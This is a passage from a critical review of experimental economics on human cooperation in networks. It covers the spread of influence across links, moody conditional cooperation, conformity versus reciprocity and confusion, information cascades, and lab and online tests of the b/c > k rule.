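The evidence that influence reaches a third link is much weaker. The effect, 0.06, appeared only in the version of the game where players could pay to punish each other. In the ordinary game, the one comparable to Suri and Watts's, influence stopped at two links. The effect at three links is also larger than Fowler and Christakis's explanation predicts. They say that an indirect effect is the product of the direct effects along the chain. The direct effect in the game with punishment was 0.18, so the effect should be about 0.03 at two links and 0.006 at three. The estimate for two links was 0.05, with a confidence interval that starts at 0.03. The estimate for three was ten times the prediction, and its interval, from 0.02 to 0.09, excludes it.

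Something besides a chain of influence, such as differences between sessions, may therefore have contributed. Random assignment mixes people within a session, but everyone in a session may share conditions such as the time of day or the way the experimenter read the instructions. Those would make people's contributions similar even if they had never met. The main regressions control for the round and the player's own earlier giving, but not for the session.

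Suri and Watts object to the definition of distance. In their own games, two people are two links apart when one fixed person stands between them. In Fowler and Christakis's data, each person joins a new group every round, so part of the "distance" is time. If one person keeps giving a lot from round to round, that can look like giving that spreads between people. The objection to a three-link rule is fair, but it doesn't overturn the two-link result, because F's choice still reached someone F had never met.

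Suri and Watts's test was probably too weak to detect a two-link effect of this size. If a seed gives 5 points more than the human it replaces, and a player is two links from two seeds, Fowler and Christakis's estimate of 0.07 implies that the player gives an extra 0.7 of a point. The product of two direct effects implies about 0.4. Games varied so much that two outliers had led to extra runs on the ring, so shifts this small would be hard to detect in 20 games. The players in between also gave less when they were next to two seeds than next to one, which left a smaller effect to pass on. Taken together, the two papers most likely mean that influence at two links exists but is weak, and that influence at three is unproven.

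### Low giving on a ring of six

Another limitation of the games with paired seeds is that all the seeds were generous, so they couldn't show whether stinginess spreads across two links. Boosey's *Conditional Cooperation in Network Public Goods Experiments* offers some evidence that it does. 72 people played in groups of six on a ring, each linked to the players on either side. They played four separate games of 15 rounds, with 100 tokens a round and a return of 0.4.

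Boosey sorted players by their choices into full contributors, free-riders, conditional cooperators and others. Conditional cooperators with a free-riding neighbour moved quickly towards giving nothing. Those with a full contributor as a neighbour kept their contributions nearly constant until the last rounds, but did not raise them towards full giving. In groups with one free-rider and five conditional cooperators, giving fell faster, and the decline spread gradually around the ring from the free-rider. A full contributor could delay the decline but not reverse it.

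Here free-riders seem to influence their neighbours more than cooperators do. But the free-riders were not randomly assigned, unlike the seeds in Suri and Watts's experiment. A player may have become a free-rider because the neighbours were already giving little, in which case the influence ran the other way. It is also somewhat circular to classify players by their behaviour during the game and then use the classification to explain that behaviour.

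Boosey's main aim was to compare information about a player's neighbourhood with information about the whole group. After each round, everyone saw the total given in their neighbourhood of three and one further figure, which changed between games. The table shows how the 72 players were classified under each version.

| Further figure shown | Full contributors | Free-riders | Conditional cooperators | Other |
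| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average contribution, neighbourhood | 16 | 6 | 37 | 13 |
| Average contribution, whole group | 13 | 9 | 28 | 22 |
| Average earnings, neighbourhood | 16 | 7 | 29 | 20 |
| Average earnings, whole group | 5 | 8 | 41 | 18 |

Conditional cooperators were more common with neighbourhood information for contributions (37 against 28) but less common for earnings (29 against 41). These results do not consistently support the idea that seeing only the neighbourhood makes people respond more to others. Full contributors were more common with neighbourhood information in both comparisons, but clearly so only for earnings.

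Some of these figures give the same information in different forms. Players already had the total contribution in their neighbourhood, and the average is that total divided by three. The average earnings of the whole group are 100 tokens plus a fifth of the average contribution, so a player who saw average earnings of 110 could work out that the average contribution was 50. The two whole-group rows therefore contain the same information, but they differ by 13 conditional cooperators. Either the form of the figure matters a great deal or the classification is noisy.

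Both possibilities count against the idea that people belong to fixed types. In a doctoral thesis that includes an experiment on the same kind of ring, Boosey (2013) found that many subjects switched between free-riding, conditional cooperation and unconditional giving when the information changed.

### Moody conditional cooperation

When players can only cooperate or defect, they can't give a little more when their neighbours do, so researchers measure how the chance of cooperating changes with the number of neighbours who cooperated in the last round. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* introduced a complication now central to this literature. Its players were 169 engineering students in Madrid on a 13×13 grid, each with eight neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and every other outcome paid nothing, so a player surrounded by eight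 defectors lost nothing by cooperating.

How players responded to their neighbours depended on their own last choice. The pattern was clearest in the second set of rounds with fixed neighbours. There, a player who had just cooperated had a better than even chance of cooperating again if at least three of the eight neighbours had cooperated, and the chance rose with each further cooperator. A player who had just defected was unlikely to cooperate however many neighbours did, and the chance fell slightly as that number rose. The Madrid experimenters called this moody conditional cooperation, treating the last choice as the player's mood. The dependence on neighbours disappeared in a randomisation test, so the overall cooperation rate alone did not produce it.

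The experimenters also found that many people hardly responded. They counted the players of each type in each part of the session, and the same 169 people took part in all three.

| Type of player | First part, fixed neighbours | Second part, reshuffled | Third part, fixed neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperated | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Mostly cooperated | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Moody conditional cooperators | 125 | 92 | 91 |
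| Mostly defected | 26 | 36 | 36 |
| Always defected | 15 | 38 | 33 |

The paper reports that 25% to 45% of players always or almost always made the same choice. The table gives 26% in the first part and 46% in the other two. Nearly all of these players were defectors. "Almost always" is loose, because it includes anyone who made the same choice more than two-thirds of the time whatever their neighbours did, and such a player could still switch quite often. The players who never changed their choice made up 9% of the total in the first part and 23% in the others.

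When the experimenters simulated a population where everyone followed the average moody rule, cooperation settled at about the level seen in the experiment, but earnings varied too little between players. Adding the stubborn types in their observed numbers corrected the variation in earnings.

Part of the "mood" may come from differences between people. Suppose that half the players cooperate 60% of the time, the other half cooperate 20% of the time, and nobody reacts to anything. Players who have just cooperated are more likely to belong to the first half, so they cooperate again 50% of the time, while players who have just defected cooperate next 33% of the time. That is a gap of 17 percentage points without any moods. The Madrid experimenters reduced this problem by excluding stubborn players and still found the gap, but the remaining players surely differed too. The upward slope of the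 line for recent cooperators is a safer finding, because such differences can't explain it.

In the Madrid experiment, players who had recently cooperated were statistically as likely to continue in the last 20 rounds as in the first 20. This counts against a simpler explanation the experimenters considered, that people cooperate until others disappoint them and then defect for good. If that were so, recent cooperators should have become less willing to continue as the game went on. The only change was in the first part, where players who had defected became less likely to return to cooperation.

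In *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2014) found moody conditional cooperation in three experiments with fixed neighbours: Traulsen's with 240 students, the first part of the Madrid session, and one in Zaragoza with 625 people on a 25×25 grid, each with four neighbours. The experiments differed in size, payoffs and instructions, and Traulsen's students saw words for cooperation where the Spanish players saw colours.

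The comparison also shows that people who cooperated more earned significantly less in all three experiments. In Madrid, the fitted line puts someone who always cooperated below someone who never did by 64% of average earnings. This casts doubt on the Madrid experimenters' suggestion that the types can coexist because they all earn about the same. That suggestion rested mainly on the last part of the session, when defectors' advantage had shrunk, so it may hold for experienced players, but similar earnings aren't a general property of these games.

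### Do defectors respond to cooperators?

The main disagreement is about people who have just defected. In *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013), these people were more likely to cooperate if more of their neighbours had cooperated.

| Data | Neighbours per player | Neighbours' earnings | After defecting, more cooperating neighbours made cooperation |
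| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traulsen's students | 4 | Shown | Less likely |
| Madrid | 8 | Shown | Slightly less likely, or no different |
| Zaragoza | 4 | Shown | Slightly less likely |
| Jordan and colleagues, fixed network | About 4 at the start | Hidden | More likely |

Jordan, Fowler, Christakis and colleagues used data from Mechanical Turk. Groups averaged 20 people and started with a fifth of all possible links. Cooperating cost 50 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour 100. After each round there was an 80% chance of another.

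Their fitted formula allows a comparison of the two directions. Take a player with four fixed neighbours in round 3. If the player has just defected, the chance of switching to cooperation is 23% when none of the neighbours cooperated and 40% when all four did. If the player has just cooperated, the chance of switching to defection is 11% when all four neighbours cooperated and 57% when none did. Both choices spread to direct neighbours, but defection spreads much more strongly. (The 23% is close to the quarter of defectors who switched when surrounded by defectors in Traulsen's experiment.)

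Jordan and colleagues offer two explanations for the disagreement about defectors. The payoffs differed between the experiments, and players in the other experiments could see their neighbours' earnings. A defector with several cooperating neighbours may be inclined to cooperate, then see that those neighbours earned less and keep defecting. Jordan and colleagues called for an experiment that varied only whether earnings were displayed.

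Grujić and Lenaerts later ran an experiment in Brussels, where players who were well ahead of a neighbour switched less often if they could see the gap in earnings. This fits the explanation, since a defector among cooperators is usually well ahead. But the analysis used earnings gaps rather than the number of cooperating neighbours, so it doesn't show that hiding earnings makes players more likely to cooperate, instead of less likely, when more of their neighbours do.

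Learning from one's own earnings is a poorer explanation. Defectors earn more when more neighbours cooperate, so players who repeat whatever paid well will keep defecting. This would produce the falling lines in the first three datasets even if mood played no part. But Jordan's players also saw their own earnings after each round, and defectors among them were more likely to return to cooperation when more neighbours cooperated. The general decline of cooperation can't explain the difference either. Early in a game, neighbours cooperate more and defectors return to cooperation more readily, so pooling the rounds pushes the slope upwards. The Madrid experimenters pooled the rounds and still found no rise, whereas Jordan and colleagues controlled for the round and found one.

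Jordan and colleagues also studied networks that players could change. After each round, the computer randomly picked 10% of pairs of players in "viscous" networks and 30% in "fluid" ones, and let one player in each pair form a link if there was none or cut the existing one. In the fluid networks, cooperation was not contagious in the first four rounds, and defectors were fairly likely to switch to cooperation whatever their neighbours did. Cooperation was strongly contagious from round 5 onwards, which was also when players stopped forming many new links.

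The proposed reason is that players cooperate early to attract new neighbours, so their current neighbours matter less. In support of this, players who had gained more new neighbours in the previous round paid less attention to what their neighbours had done. Defection, however, spread in every round on all three kinds of network, even though a cooperator in a fluid network could have cut the link to a defector instead. Jordan and colleagues suggest that people want to respond to unfairness immediately, and the chance to cut a link may not come for several rounds.

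"Contagion" here means influence between direct neighbours. The paper's findings don't show whether generosity travels two or three links, so they conflict with the grid experiments but not with Suri and Watts, who also found that people respond to the neighbours they can see.

### When neighbours change every round

If players follow neighbours in order to reward or punish them, they should stop once the neighbours change every round. This is roughly what happened in Madrid. In the reshuffled part of the session, conditional cooperators who had just cooperated became less likely to continue when more of their last neighbours had cooperated. The experimenters concluded that moody conditional cooperation comes from reciprocity.

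Grujić and colleagues found otherwise in Traulsen's data. Students followed the moody pattern whether their neighbours were reshuffled or fixed, with no significant difference between the two treatments. When the analysis ignored a player's own last choice, the number of cooperating neighbours made no difference to the chance of cooperating. With more cooperating neighbours, that chance rose for players who had just cooperated and fell for those who had just defected, and the two effects cancelled out. An analysis that doesn't separate the two cases can therefore miss conditional cooperation altogether.

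Experience may explain the conflict. The Madrid players had played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours before the reshuffled rounds and had learned what reciprocity could and could not achieve, while Traulsen's reshuffled students were new to the game. Those students, like the regrouped players Fowler and Christakis studied, were responding to people they were unlikely to face in the next round, so reciprocity towards those people can't explain their response. They may instead have changed their expectations about everyone else, learned from their own earnings, or gone along with what most people did.

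## When is following the neighbours herd behaviour?

Players in public-goods games tend to match the people around them, but only part of this is herd behaviour, meaning following the majority for its own sake. Players may also match others to learn from them, to earn more or to repay them. In one experiment that measured such conformity alongside the main alternative explanations, conformity accounted for about a tenth of the tendency to match. Some larger estimates of herding are hard to distinguish from the effects of random choice.

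### Four reasons to do as others do

When a player cooperates after most of their neighbours cooperated in the previous round, there are four possible explanations. Each predicts a different response if the experimenter changes the game.

| Reason | Why the player follows | How to recognise it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | The neighbours may know which choice is better | Following stops once the player knows everything the neighbours know |
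| Payoffs | A choice earns more when others make it too | Following reverses when the less common choice pays more |
| Reciprocity | The neighbours' choices helped or hurt the player | The player ignores people whose choices cannot affect them |
| Conformity | The choice is common | Following continues when none of the other reasons applies |

In a public-goods game where giving nothing always earns a player the most within a round, immediate payoffs cannot be the reason for following the neighbours. Over several rounds with the same neighbours, matching their generous contributions can still earn a player more if it keeps them generous.

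People can also behave alike without following anyone, for example if all the players in a session heard the same unclear instructions. *Herd Behaviour in Public Goods Games* (Pereda, 2024) lists such "correlated effects" among the causes of herding.

### How an information cascade works

*How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) describes a classroom experiment with an urn of three balls. The urn is equally likely to hold two red balls and one blue, or two blue and one red. Students take turns drawing a ball, looking at it in private, putting it back and announcing which colour they think is in the majority.

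1. The first student draws red and guesses red, so everyone can tell which ball it was.
2. The second student also draws red and guesses red. With a blue ball the evidence would have been tied, and we can assume the student would have gone with their own ball. This guess therefore reveals the ball too.
3. The third student draws blue. The student now knows of two red balls and one blue, which makes a red majority twice as likely as a blue one, and guesses red.
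4. The fourth student knows that the third would have guessed red with either ball, and so has learned nothing from that guess. The fourth student is in the same position as the third and also guesses red, as does everyone after that.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) defines a cascade as occurring when a person's best choice no longer depends on their private information. The students are behaving sensibly, but they can all be wrong. If the majority is really blue, the first two students both draw red with probability 1/9 and both draw blue with probability 4/9. Otherwise their guesses cancel out and the process starts again. One cascade in five therefore settles on the wrong colour, however large the class. If the students showed the balls they drew instead of announcing guesses, a large class would almost never be wrong.

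Cascades are also fragile, because everyone is relying on the same two balls. If the fourth student held up a blue ball and the fifth also drew blue, the fifth would know of two balls of each colour and could reasonably guess blue.

*Social Interaction Effects in the Laboratory and Society*, an early draft by Nicholas Bardsley and Rupert Sausgruber, argues that cascades do not apply to public-goods games because there is no uncertainty about which choice serves a player best. This is true of players who understand the instructions, but the black-box and Lausanne experiments suggest that many do not. A confused player may well treat other people's contributions as evidence about what pays.

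### Removing the reasons one at a time

*Conformism and reciprocity in public good provision* (Bardsley and Sausgruber, 2005), the published version of that study, separated conformity from reciprocity by showing players the contributions of a group that could not affect their earnings. According to the draft, players were in groups of six, with 10 tokens each and a return of 0.5. In some groups, players saw the contributions of their own groupmates and of six people in another group. Someone who only wants to reciprocate should ignore the other group.

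Bardsley and Sausgruber wanted to see how players reacted when, for example, their own group was generous and the other was stingy. Such combinations are rare, so they gave each player 13 tasks, 12 with invented contributions and one with the real ones. Players knew this, but not which task was real, so they had a reason to take every task seriously. They responded to the other group's contributions even though that group was irrelevant to them. Katuščák and Miklánek (2022), in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, report that the study attributed a third of the matching to conformity and two thirds to reciprocity.

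They think a third is too low. The player's own groupmates had also seen the other group's contributions, so if they gave something different, the player might assume they had a good reason and follow them instead.

Katuščák and Miklánek tested more explanations in groups of four, with 10 tokens each and a return of 0.75. They used the strategy method, with players responding to the average of three numbers, and changed where the numbers came from:

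- In one version, the numbers were the groupmates' own contributions, so every explanation could apply.
- In another, the groupmates' contributions were set equal to those of three outsiders. The groupmates had not chosen them, so the player had nothing to reciprocate.
- In another, a computer generated the groupmates' contributions at random. There was no human behaviour to conform to, but a player might still want to avoid earning much more or less than the others.
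- In the last, the numbers had nothing to do with anyone's contribution. Only confusion remained, along with anchoring, which is the pull of a number one has just seen.

Players still gave more when the irrelevant numbers were higher, and about two thirds of the matching remained in this last version. Aversion to unequal earnings accounted for about a quarter of the matching, conformity for a tenth and reciprocity for almost nothing. The effect of conformity was only borderline statistically significant. When Katuščák and Miklánek repeated the first and last versions with different people in each, 59% of the matching remained, or 45% among people who had shown a strong understanding of the instructions.

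Without confusion and anchoring, conformity makes up 10/35 of the rest, or 29%, which is close to the one-third in the earlier study. What Bardsley and Sausgruber counted as reciprocity may therefore have been mostly a dislike of unequal earnings, since their design did not separate the two. The agreement could be a coincidence, because confusion probably affected their results too. The shares also depend on the assumption that the motives add up, so that removing them in a different order would give the same answer.

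### When matching pays

Zhang and Du (2017), in *Network Effects on Strategic Interactions*, use "herding" for a game in which the payoff from a choice rises as more neighbours make it. In their "shirking" game the payoff falls as more neighbours make the same choice, as when a region can leave pollution control to the regions around it. Someone who follows their neighbours in the herding game may do so because it earns them more, which is not herd behaviour in the sense used here.

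The players were 160 people, mostly undergraduates, at a Chinese university. They played 20 rounds in groups of eight, choosing 1 or 0. Each player's number of neighbours, two or three, stayed the same throughout, but the neighbours themselves changed every round.

| Neighbours who choose 1 | Herding: earnings from 1 | Herding: earnings from 0 | Shirking: earnings from 1 | Shirking: earnings from 0 |
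| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 175 | 175 | 100 |
| 2 | 275 | 225 | 225 | 275 |
| 3 | 335 | 260 | 260 | 335 |

In the herding game, 1 is the better choice if at least two neighbours choose it. In the shirking game, it is better if fewer than two do. The instructions told players this directly. In both games the group earns most when everyone chooses 1.

Zhang and Du used two networks. Half of the players in the denser one had three neighbours, compared with a quarter in the sparser one. The table shows how often players chose 1.

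| Game | Network | Players with two neighbours | Players with three neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Herding | Denser | 90.5% | 92.0% |
| Herding | Sparser | 60.7% | 74.0% |
| Shirking | Denser | 74.8% | 35.3% |
| Shirking | Sparser | 66.7% | 35.5% |

A third neighbour makes it more likely that at least two neighbours will choose 1. This makes choosing 1 more attractive in the herding game and less attractive in the shirking game, and players' choices shifted accordingly. The shift was 31 to 40 percentage points in the shirking game. In the herding game it was 13 points on the sparser network and almost zero on the denser one, where nearly everyone chose 1 anyway.

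Some players in the herding game may also have followed others at a loss. On the sparser network, about 65% of neighbours chose 1. If they did so independently, a player with two neighbours would lose about 25 points on average by choosing 1, while a player with three would gain about 21. Yet players with two neighbours chose 1 61% of the time. They could have been conforming or trying to help the group. The result could also come from averaging across groups, because choosing 1 gains points in a group where nearly everyone else does the same. Zhang and Du had only five groups for each combination of game and network, and coordination in a herding game is self-reinforcing, so chance differences between groups could also explain part of the gap between networks.

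### Following a majority of bots

A cleaner test of herd behaviour uses a game in which the majority's choice always pays less. In *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions*, Verginer, Vaccario and Ronzani (2025) had 1,997 people in Britain each play 11 rounds of such a game with 20 bots. A player who cooperated earned 6 points for every bot that cooperated and 4 for every bot that defected. A player who defected earned 10 points for every bot that cooperated and nothing for every bot that defected. If n bots cooperate, cooperating therefore earns 80 + 2n and defecting earns 10n.

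| Bots that cooperate | Earnings from cooperating | Earnings from defecting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 88 | 40 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 16 | 112 | 160 |

Joining the majority lowers a participant's payoff by 48 points in both the top and bottom rows. The bots followed a script in which 10% cooperated at the start, half in round 6 and 90% at the end. Participants could see the bots' choices from the previous round. Verginer and colleagues wanted people to look to others for guidance, so they made the payoffs harder to work out by presenting the 4 points as a bonus.

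They then compared how often each person cooperated when most bots defected and when most bots cooperated. By this measure, 30% of participants followed the majority, 50% went against it, and 20% cooperated equally often in both cases.

Verginer and colleagues compare the 30% share of followers with a theoretical prediction of zero, but random choice would produce a higher share. There were five rounds before the even split and five after it. Someone who tossed a coin every round would have about a 38% chance of cooperating more often in the later five, and so of being counted as a follower.

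Round 6 is more informative because it wasn't used to sort the participants. In that round, the followers cooperated 83% of the time, and those who had gone against the majority cooperated 48% of the time. The two groups would have cooperated at the same rate if everyone had chosen at random, so some of the followers were not choosing at random. They were not necessarily responding to the majority, though. The bots' cooperation only rose, so participants who grew more cooperative for another reason, such as slowly understanding how the bonus worked, would also count as followers. Reversing the bots' script for half of the participants, so that the bots' cooperation fell, would separate the two explanations.

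Half of the participants knew that they were playing with bots, and the others had instructions that said "players" instead of "bots". The wording changed what people believed about their opponents, but cooperation differed by only about one percentage point, and the share of followers did not differ significantly. Reciprocity is therefore an unlikely motive, since people who know they are playing with bots have nobody to reciprocate with. Participants could still have been looking for information, because the payoffs were deliberately hard to work out.

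### Crowds of 100 and 1,000

Following the majority might matter more in a crowd, where no single person can be rewarded or punished. *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* (Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues, 2019) reports public-goods games with 100 players and one with 1,000. Each day for 14 days, players could give 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 of their 10 points to a shared fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by ten in both sizes of game, so each point contributed returned 0.1 points to each player in a group of 100 and 0.01 in the group of 1,000.

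Size made no noticeable difference to average contributions. The way players learned about the others' contributions mattered much more.

| What players saw | Games | Where contributions gathered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The average | One with 100 players, one with 1,000 | Around the middle |
| The average and how many people gave each amount | Two with 100 | Around 60% to 80% of the maximum |
| Only how many people gave each amount | Two with 100 | At everything and nothing |

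Average contributions were similar in all six games. Players who saw only the distribution could easily have calculated the average, so the displays differed more in form than in content. Pereda and colleagues suggest that the split between contributing everything and contributing nothing, which was clear by round 6, could be herding. But if everyone had followed a single majority, contributions would have clustered around one amount. Two clusters look more like people choosing whichever common extreme suits them.

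The individual records give little sign of herding either. In each game, the contributions of between 46% and 64% of players had no significant correlation with the group's average or its two most common contributions. With 14 decisions per person, this test would miss weak following, but it would also count as followers people whose contributions happened to fall at the same time as the group's. In a stricter test, the group's past contributions did not help to predict a player's next one for about 70% of players in the smaller games and 93% in the game of 1,000. Each version ran only once or twice, and the two games that showed players both kinds of information had rather different results.

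Pereda later modelled players who want to align with the group and pay no attention to earnings. Each simulated player starts with a belief about how common the six possible donations are, sees how many people chose each one, and updates the belief. The player then gives the amount x with probability

(c_x + α_x) / (n + α_0)

where c_x is the number of people who gave x, n is the number of players, α_x is the weight that the starting belief puts on x, and α_0 is the sum of those weights. In the simplest version every α_x is 0.5, so α_0 is 3. If 30 of 100 players gave everything, the chance of giving everything after the first update is 30.5/103, or 29.6%. This is almost the same as copying one person picked at random.

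Group size matters in this model because chance has a larger effect in small groups. If each player has a 30% chance of giving everything, the share who do so will typically differ from 30% by about 4.6 percentage points in a group of 100 and 1.4 points in a group of 1,000. Small groups can therefore drift far from their starting pattern, while large ones stay close to it. In the version that best resembled the experiments, 5% of players always gave everything and 6% always gave nothing. Contributions moved towards these two extremes in 86% of the simulations with 100 players, but most simulations with 1,000 players stayed near the starting pattern.

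Pereda concludes that the model reproduces the behaviour of groups of 100 but not of 1,000, and suggests that people may be unable to keep track of so many others. But the comparison is not a fair test, because people in the game of 1,000 saw only the average, whereas the model assumes that players see the distribution. The model's success with 100 players is not strong evidence that people align with the group either, because the shares of fixed players and the starting belief both came from the same experiments.

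### Two paths in Honduran villages

The villagers in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* seem at first a better example of people following their groups. The 2,591 participants played ten rounds in fixed groups of five without knowing who their groupmates were. Each had 12 lempiras a round, compared with a typical local daily income of about 50. Contributions were doubled and shared equally among the group.

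Average giving fell from just over 7 lempiras to about 6, and after round 3 contributions separated into a low and a high cluster. A two-state statistical model estimated average contributions of 4.1 lempiras in the low state and 9.1 in the high state. In any round, a player had a 0.9% chance of leaving the low state and a 2.6% chance of leaving the high one. At those rates, 92% of players who started in the low state and 79% of those who started in the high state would stay there through all nine changes of round.

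Villages where more than about 60% of players started above 5.75 lempiras were likely to finish high, which the study presents as tipping. But players saw only their own group's results, so they could not have been following a village majority. The overall decline in giving might produce a similar threshold without any tipping. The share of players giving at least 6 lempiras dropped from 59% to 48% during the game, so a village would need to start at around 60% just to finish at around half.

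Players who gave less than 5.75 tended to give more in the next round, and those who gave more than 5.75 tended to give less. Contributions therefore moved towards 5.75, so it is not a tipping point in the usual sense either, since they would move away from one. Part of this movement is unavoidable, because someone who gives 12 cannot give more and someone who gives nothing cannot give less.

Estimates of how much groupmates influenced one another also conflict. In one model, a player's contribution was almost unrelated to what the groupmates had given in the previous round. In another, players matched a change in their groupmates' average one for one. The second model isolates the groupmates' influence by using what they gave two rounds earlier, which is valid only if that earlier giving affects the player solely through what the groupmates gave in the last round. That assumption is doubtful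 in a fixed group, where players remember earlier rounds and each player's own past giving has already influenced the others.

One-for-one matching is still plausible, since players in Suri and Watts's experiment also responded to computer players about one for one, measured against the average of a player's five neighbours. But the Honduran study explains the split with a theory in which players dislike giving what the group gave last time, which is the opposite of matching.

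### When copying is a mistake

Copying others can help even when they have no extra information. In *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026), people guessed the majority colour of an urn that held six balls of one colour and four of the other. In each of 20 rounds, each person in a group of eight made a guess and then saw a new ball drawn from the urn. In one version, players saw all the balls the group had drawn. In the other, they also saw everyone's past guesses.

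The other players' guesses contained no new information about the urn, so a perfect reasoner would have ignored them. But players who saw them were right about 5 percentage points more often. When the numbers of red and green balls drawn so far were close, the share of players' guesses that agreed with the evidence rose from 73% to 79% if they could see what others had guessed. Players relied on the others mainly in these cases, and mostly ignored them when the balls gave strong evidence.

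The likely reason is that counting balls is tedious and people make different mistakes. If seven people each have a 73% chance of reading the evidence correctly and their mistakes are independent, their majority is right 91% of the time. This advantage shrinks if they copy one another. Agranov and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people guessed four at a time and would have done much better on average by ignoring the earlier guesses. In their own experiment, players who saw other people's guesses but not other people's balls did better than players who saw only their own balls, but groups of eight did no better than groups of four. As in a cascade, much of the information behind a guess seems not to reach the other players.

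Copying is therefore sensible when people are all looking for the same answer and have worked on it separately. In public-goods games, players usually aren't all looking for the same answer. A neighbour who gives may be trying to help the group or may be confused about the payoffs, and either way the gift is poor evidence about what earns the giver most. A player who wants only money should give nothing whatever the majority does, so copying a generous majority is a mistake and copying a stingy one is right only by luck. For a player who wants the group to do well, the mistake is copying a stingy majority, because that adds to the decline in giving.

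## How do payoffs and social surroundings steer exploration?

Payoffs seem to affect how readily players give up cooperation, but not how readily they try it. According to evolutionary theory, cooperation should last on a fixed network if the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) is larger than the number of neighbours (k). In the ring games of Rand and colleagues, cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 5.1% of the time when b/c was larger than k, and 14.1% of the time when it was not. Defectors whose neighbours all defected tried cooperation about one time in six in both cases.

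### Where the rule comes from

*A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) models a large population in which each individual either always cooperates or always defects. At each step a random individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the gap, with better odds for those who have earned more. For human players, dying represents dropping one's choice and adopting a neighbour's. Selection favours cooperation if a single cooperator's chance of eventually taking over a population of N is greater than 1/N, which is its chance if payoffs make no difference.

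The rule follows from comparing a cooperator and a defector who are competing for the same gap.

1. Both were neighbours of the individual who died, so that individual affected their earnings equally. That leaves k − 1 other neighbours each.
2. Winners place copies of themselves next door, so cooperators tend to live beside cooperators. If payoffs have only a slight influence on who wins, the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperating neighbour than the defector has.
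3. This extra neighbour is worth b. Helping all k neighbours costs the cooperator ck.
4. The cooperator therefore earns more if b is greater than ck, or b/c > k.

Suppose a row of cooperators meets a row of defectors on a ring where each player has two neighbours (k = 2), and cooperating costs 10 points per neighbour and gives each neighbour b points. If b is 60, the last cooperator sits between a cooperator who earns 100 and a defector who earns 60. The first defector sits between a cooperator who earns 40 and a defector who earns nothing. Both are more likely to copy a cooperator, so the row of cooperators tends to grow. If b is 20, each of them sees a tie and the border drifts at random.

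In these games, b/c > k also means that one cooperating neighbour covers the whole cost of cooperating. With k = 4, a single cooperating neighbour covers the 40-point cost if b is 60 but not if b is 20. Rand and colleagues suggest that the rule may therefore work even for people who don't copy successful neighbours, as long as they will cooperate whenever it leaves them no worse off than if everybody defected.

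The rule depends heavily on how individuals update. If they weigh their own earnings along with their neighbours', Ohtsuki and colleagues find that cooperation needs b/c > k + 2. If a successful individual is chosen first and then replaces a random neighbour, selection never favours cooperation. Experiments also begin with many scattered cooperators rather than one. *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) extends the theory to any starting arrangement, and *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) replaces k with an "effective degree" for some networks whose links differ in strength. These results do not make the rule a theory of human players, so experiments are needed to test whether it predicts what people do.

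### Testing the rule on a ring

Rand and colleagues first ran a laboratory test of a case where cooperation should succeed easily, with a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 6 and two neighbours per player (k = 2). The 109 students played 50 rounds on a ring. In seven sessions they kept their places throughout, and in six they moved to new places every round. Cooperation began at similar levels in both conditions, then declined among players with reshuffled neighbours but showed no significant trend among those with fixed neighbours. In the second half of the game, the odds of cooperating were less than half as high with reshuffled neighbours, equivalent to cooperation rates of 50% against 70%.

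The online experiment, with 1,163 players and 15 rounds, set b/c and k each to 2, 4 or 6.

| | b/c = 2 | b/c = 4 | b/c = 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k = 2 | Equal | Condition met | Condition met |
| k = 4 | Not met | Equal | Condition met |
| k = 6 | Not met | Not met | Equal |

Each of the nine combinations had four sessions of about 24 people, and each of the three that met the condition also had four sessions with reshuffled neighbours. The next table pools the combinations and counts the "equal" ones as failures.

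| | Fixed, b/c > k | Fixed, b/c ≤ k | Reshuffled, b/c > k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperation in rounds 9 to 15 | No significant change | Declined | Declined |
| Assortment | 0.14 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Cooperators' earnings per round minus defectors' | −7 points | −43 points | −25 points |

In the last round, the odds of cooperating were about twice as high where b/c > k as in the other fixed networks. As the rule implies, cooperation was higher where b/c > k than where b/c = k, and no higher where b/c = k than where b/c < k. Even where b/c > k, cooperation was stable only in the second half of the game. Over all 15 rounds it fell there too, about half as fast as in the other fixed networks.

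The earnings show how far clustering helped. On average, a cooperator earns more than a defector by

k × (b × assortment − c)

where c is 10 points. To break even, cooperators need an assortment of c/b, which is 0.25 when b/c is 4 and 0.17 when it is 6. The measured average of 0.14 falls just short of both, so cooperators got back most of what they paid but not quite all of it. The remaining gap of 7 points was not statistically significant. (The average includes the first rounds, before clusters had formed, so cooperators may have broken even later.)

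Cooperation declined in the reshuffled sessions even though they had the same payoffs as the fixed ones, so high benefits alone don't sustain cooperation. The difference also can't be explained by players at a high b/c being slow to notice that defecting pays more, because that would have slowed the decline in the reshuffled sessions too.

It is less clear that b/c > k marks the exact boundary. When Rand and colleagues controlled for b/c, the difference in last-round cooperation shrank but remained significant (P = 0.047). Their analyses of cooperation do not control for k, and two of the three successful combinations had two neighbours while none had six. When everyone has two neighbours, each player accounts for half of what a neighbour sees, so a defection stands out and is more likely to provoke a response. Cooperation might therefore last longer with fewer neighbours because reciprocity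 works better, even if clustering has no effect.

Rand and colleagues reject repeated play as the explanation, because players in the unsuccessful combinations also met the same neighbours every round. But reciprocity should work better when benefits are high and neighbours are few, so the failure of those combinations doesn't rule out reciprocity.

### How often players broke ranks

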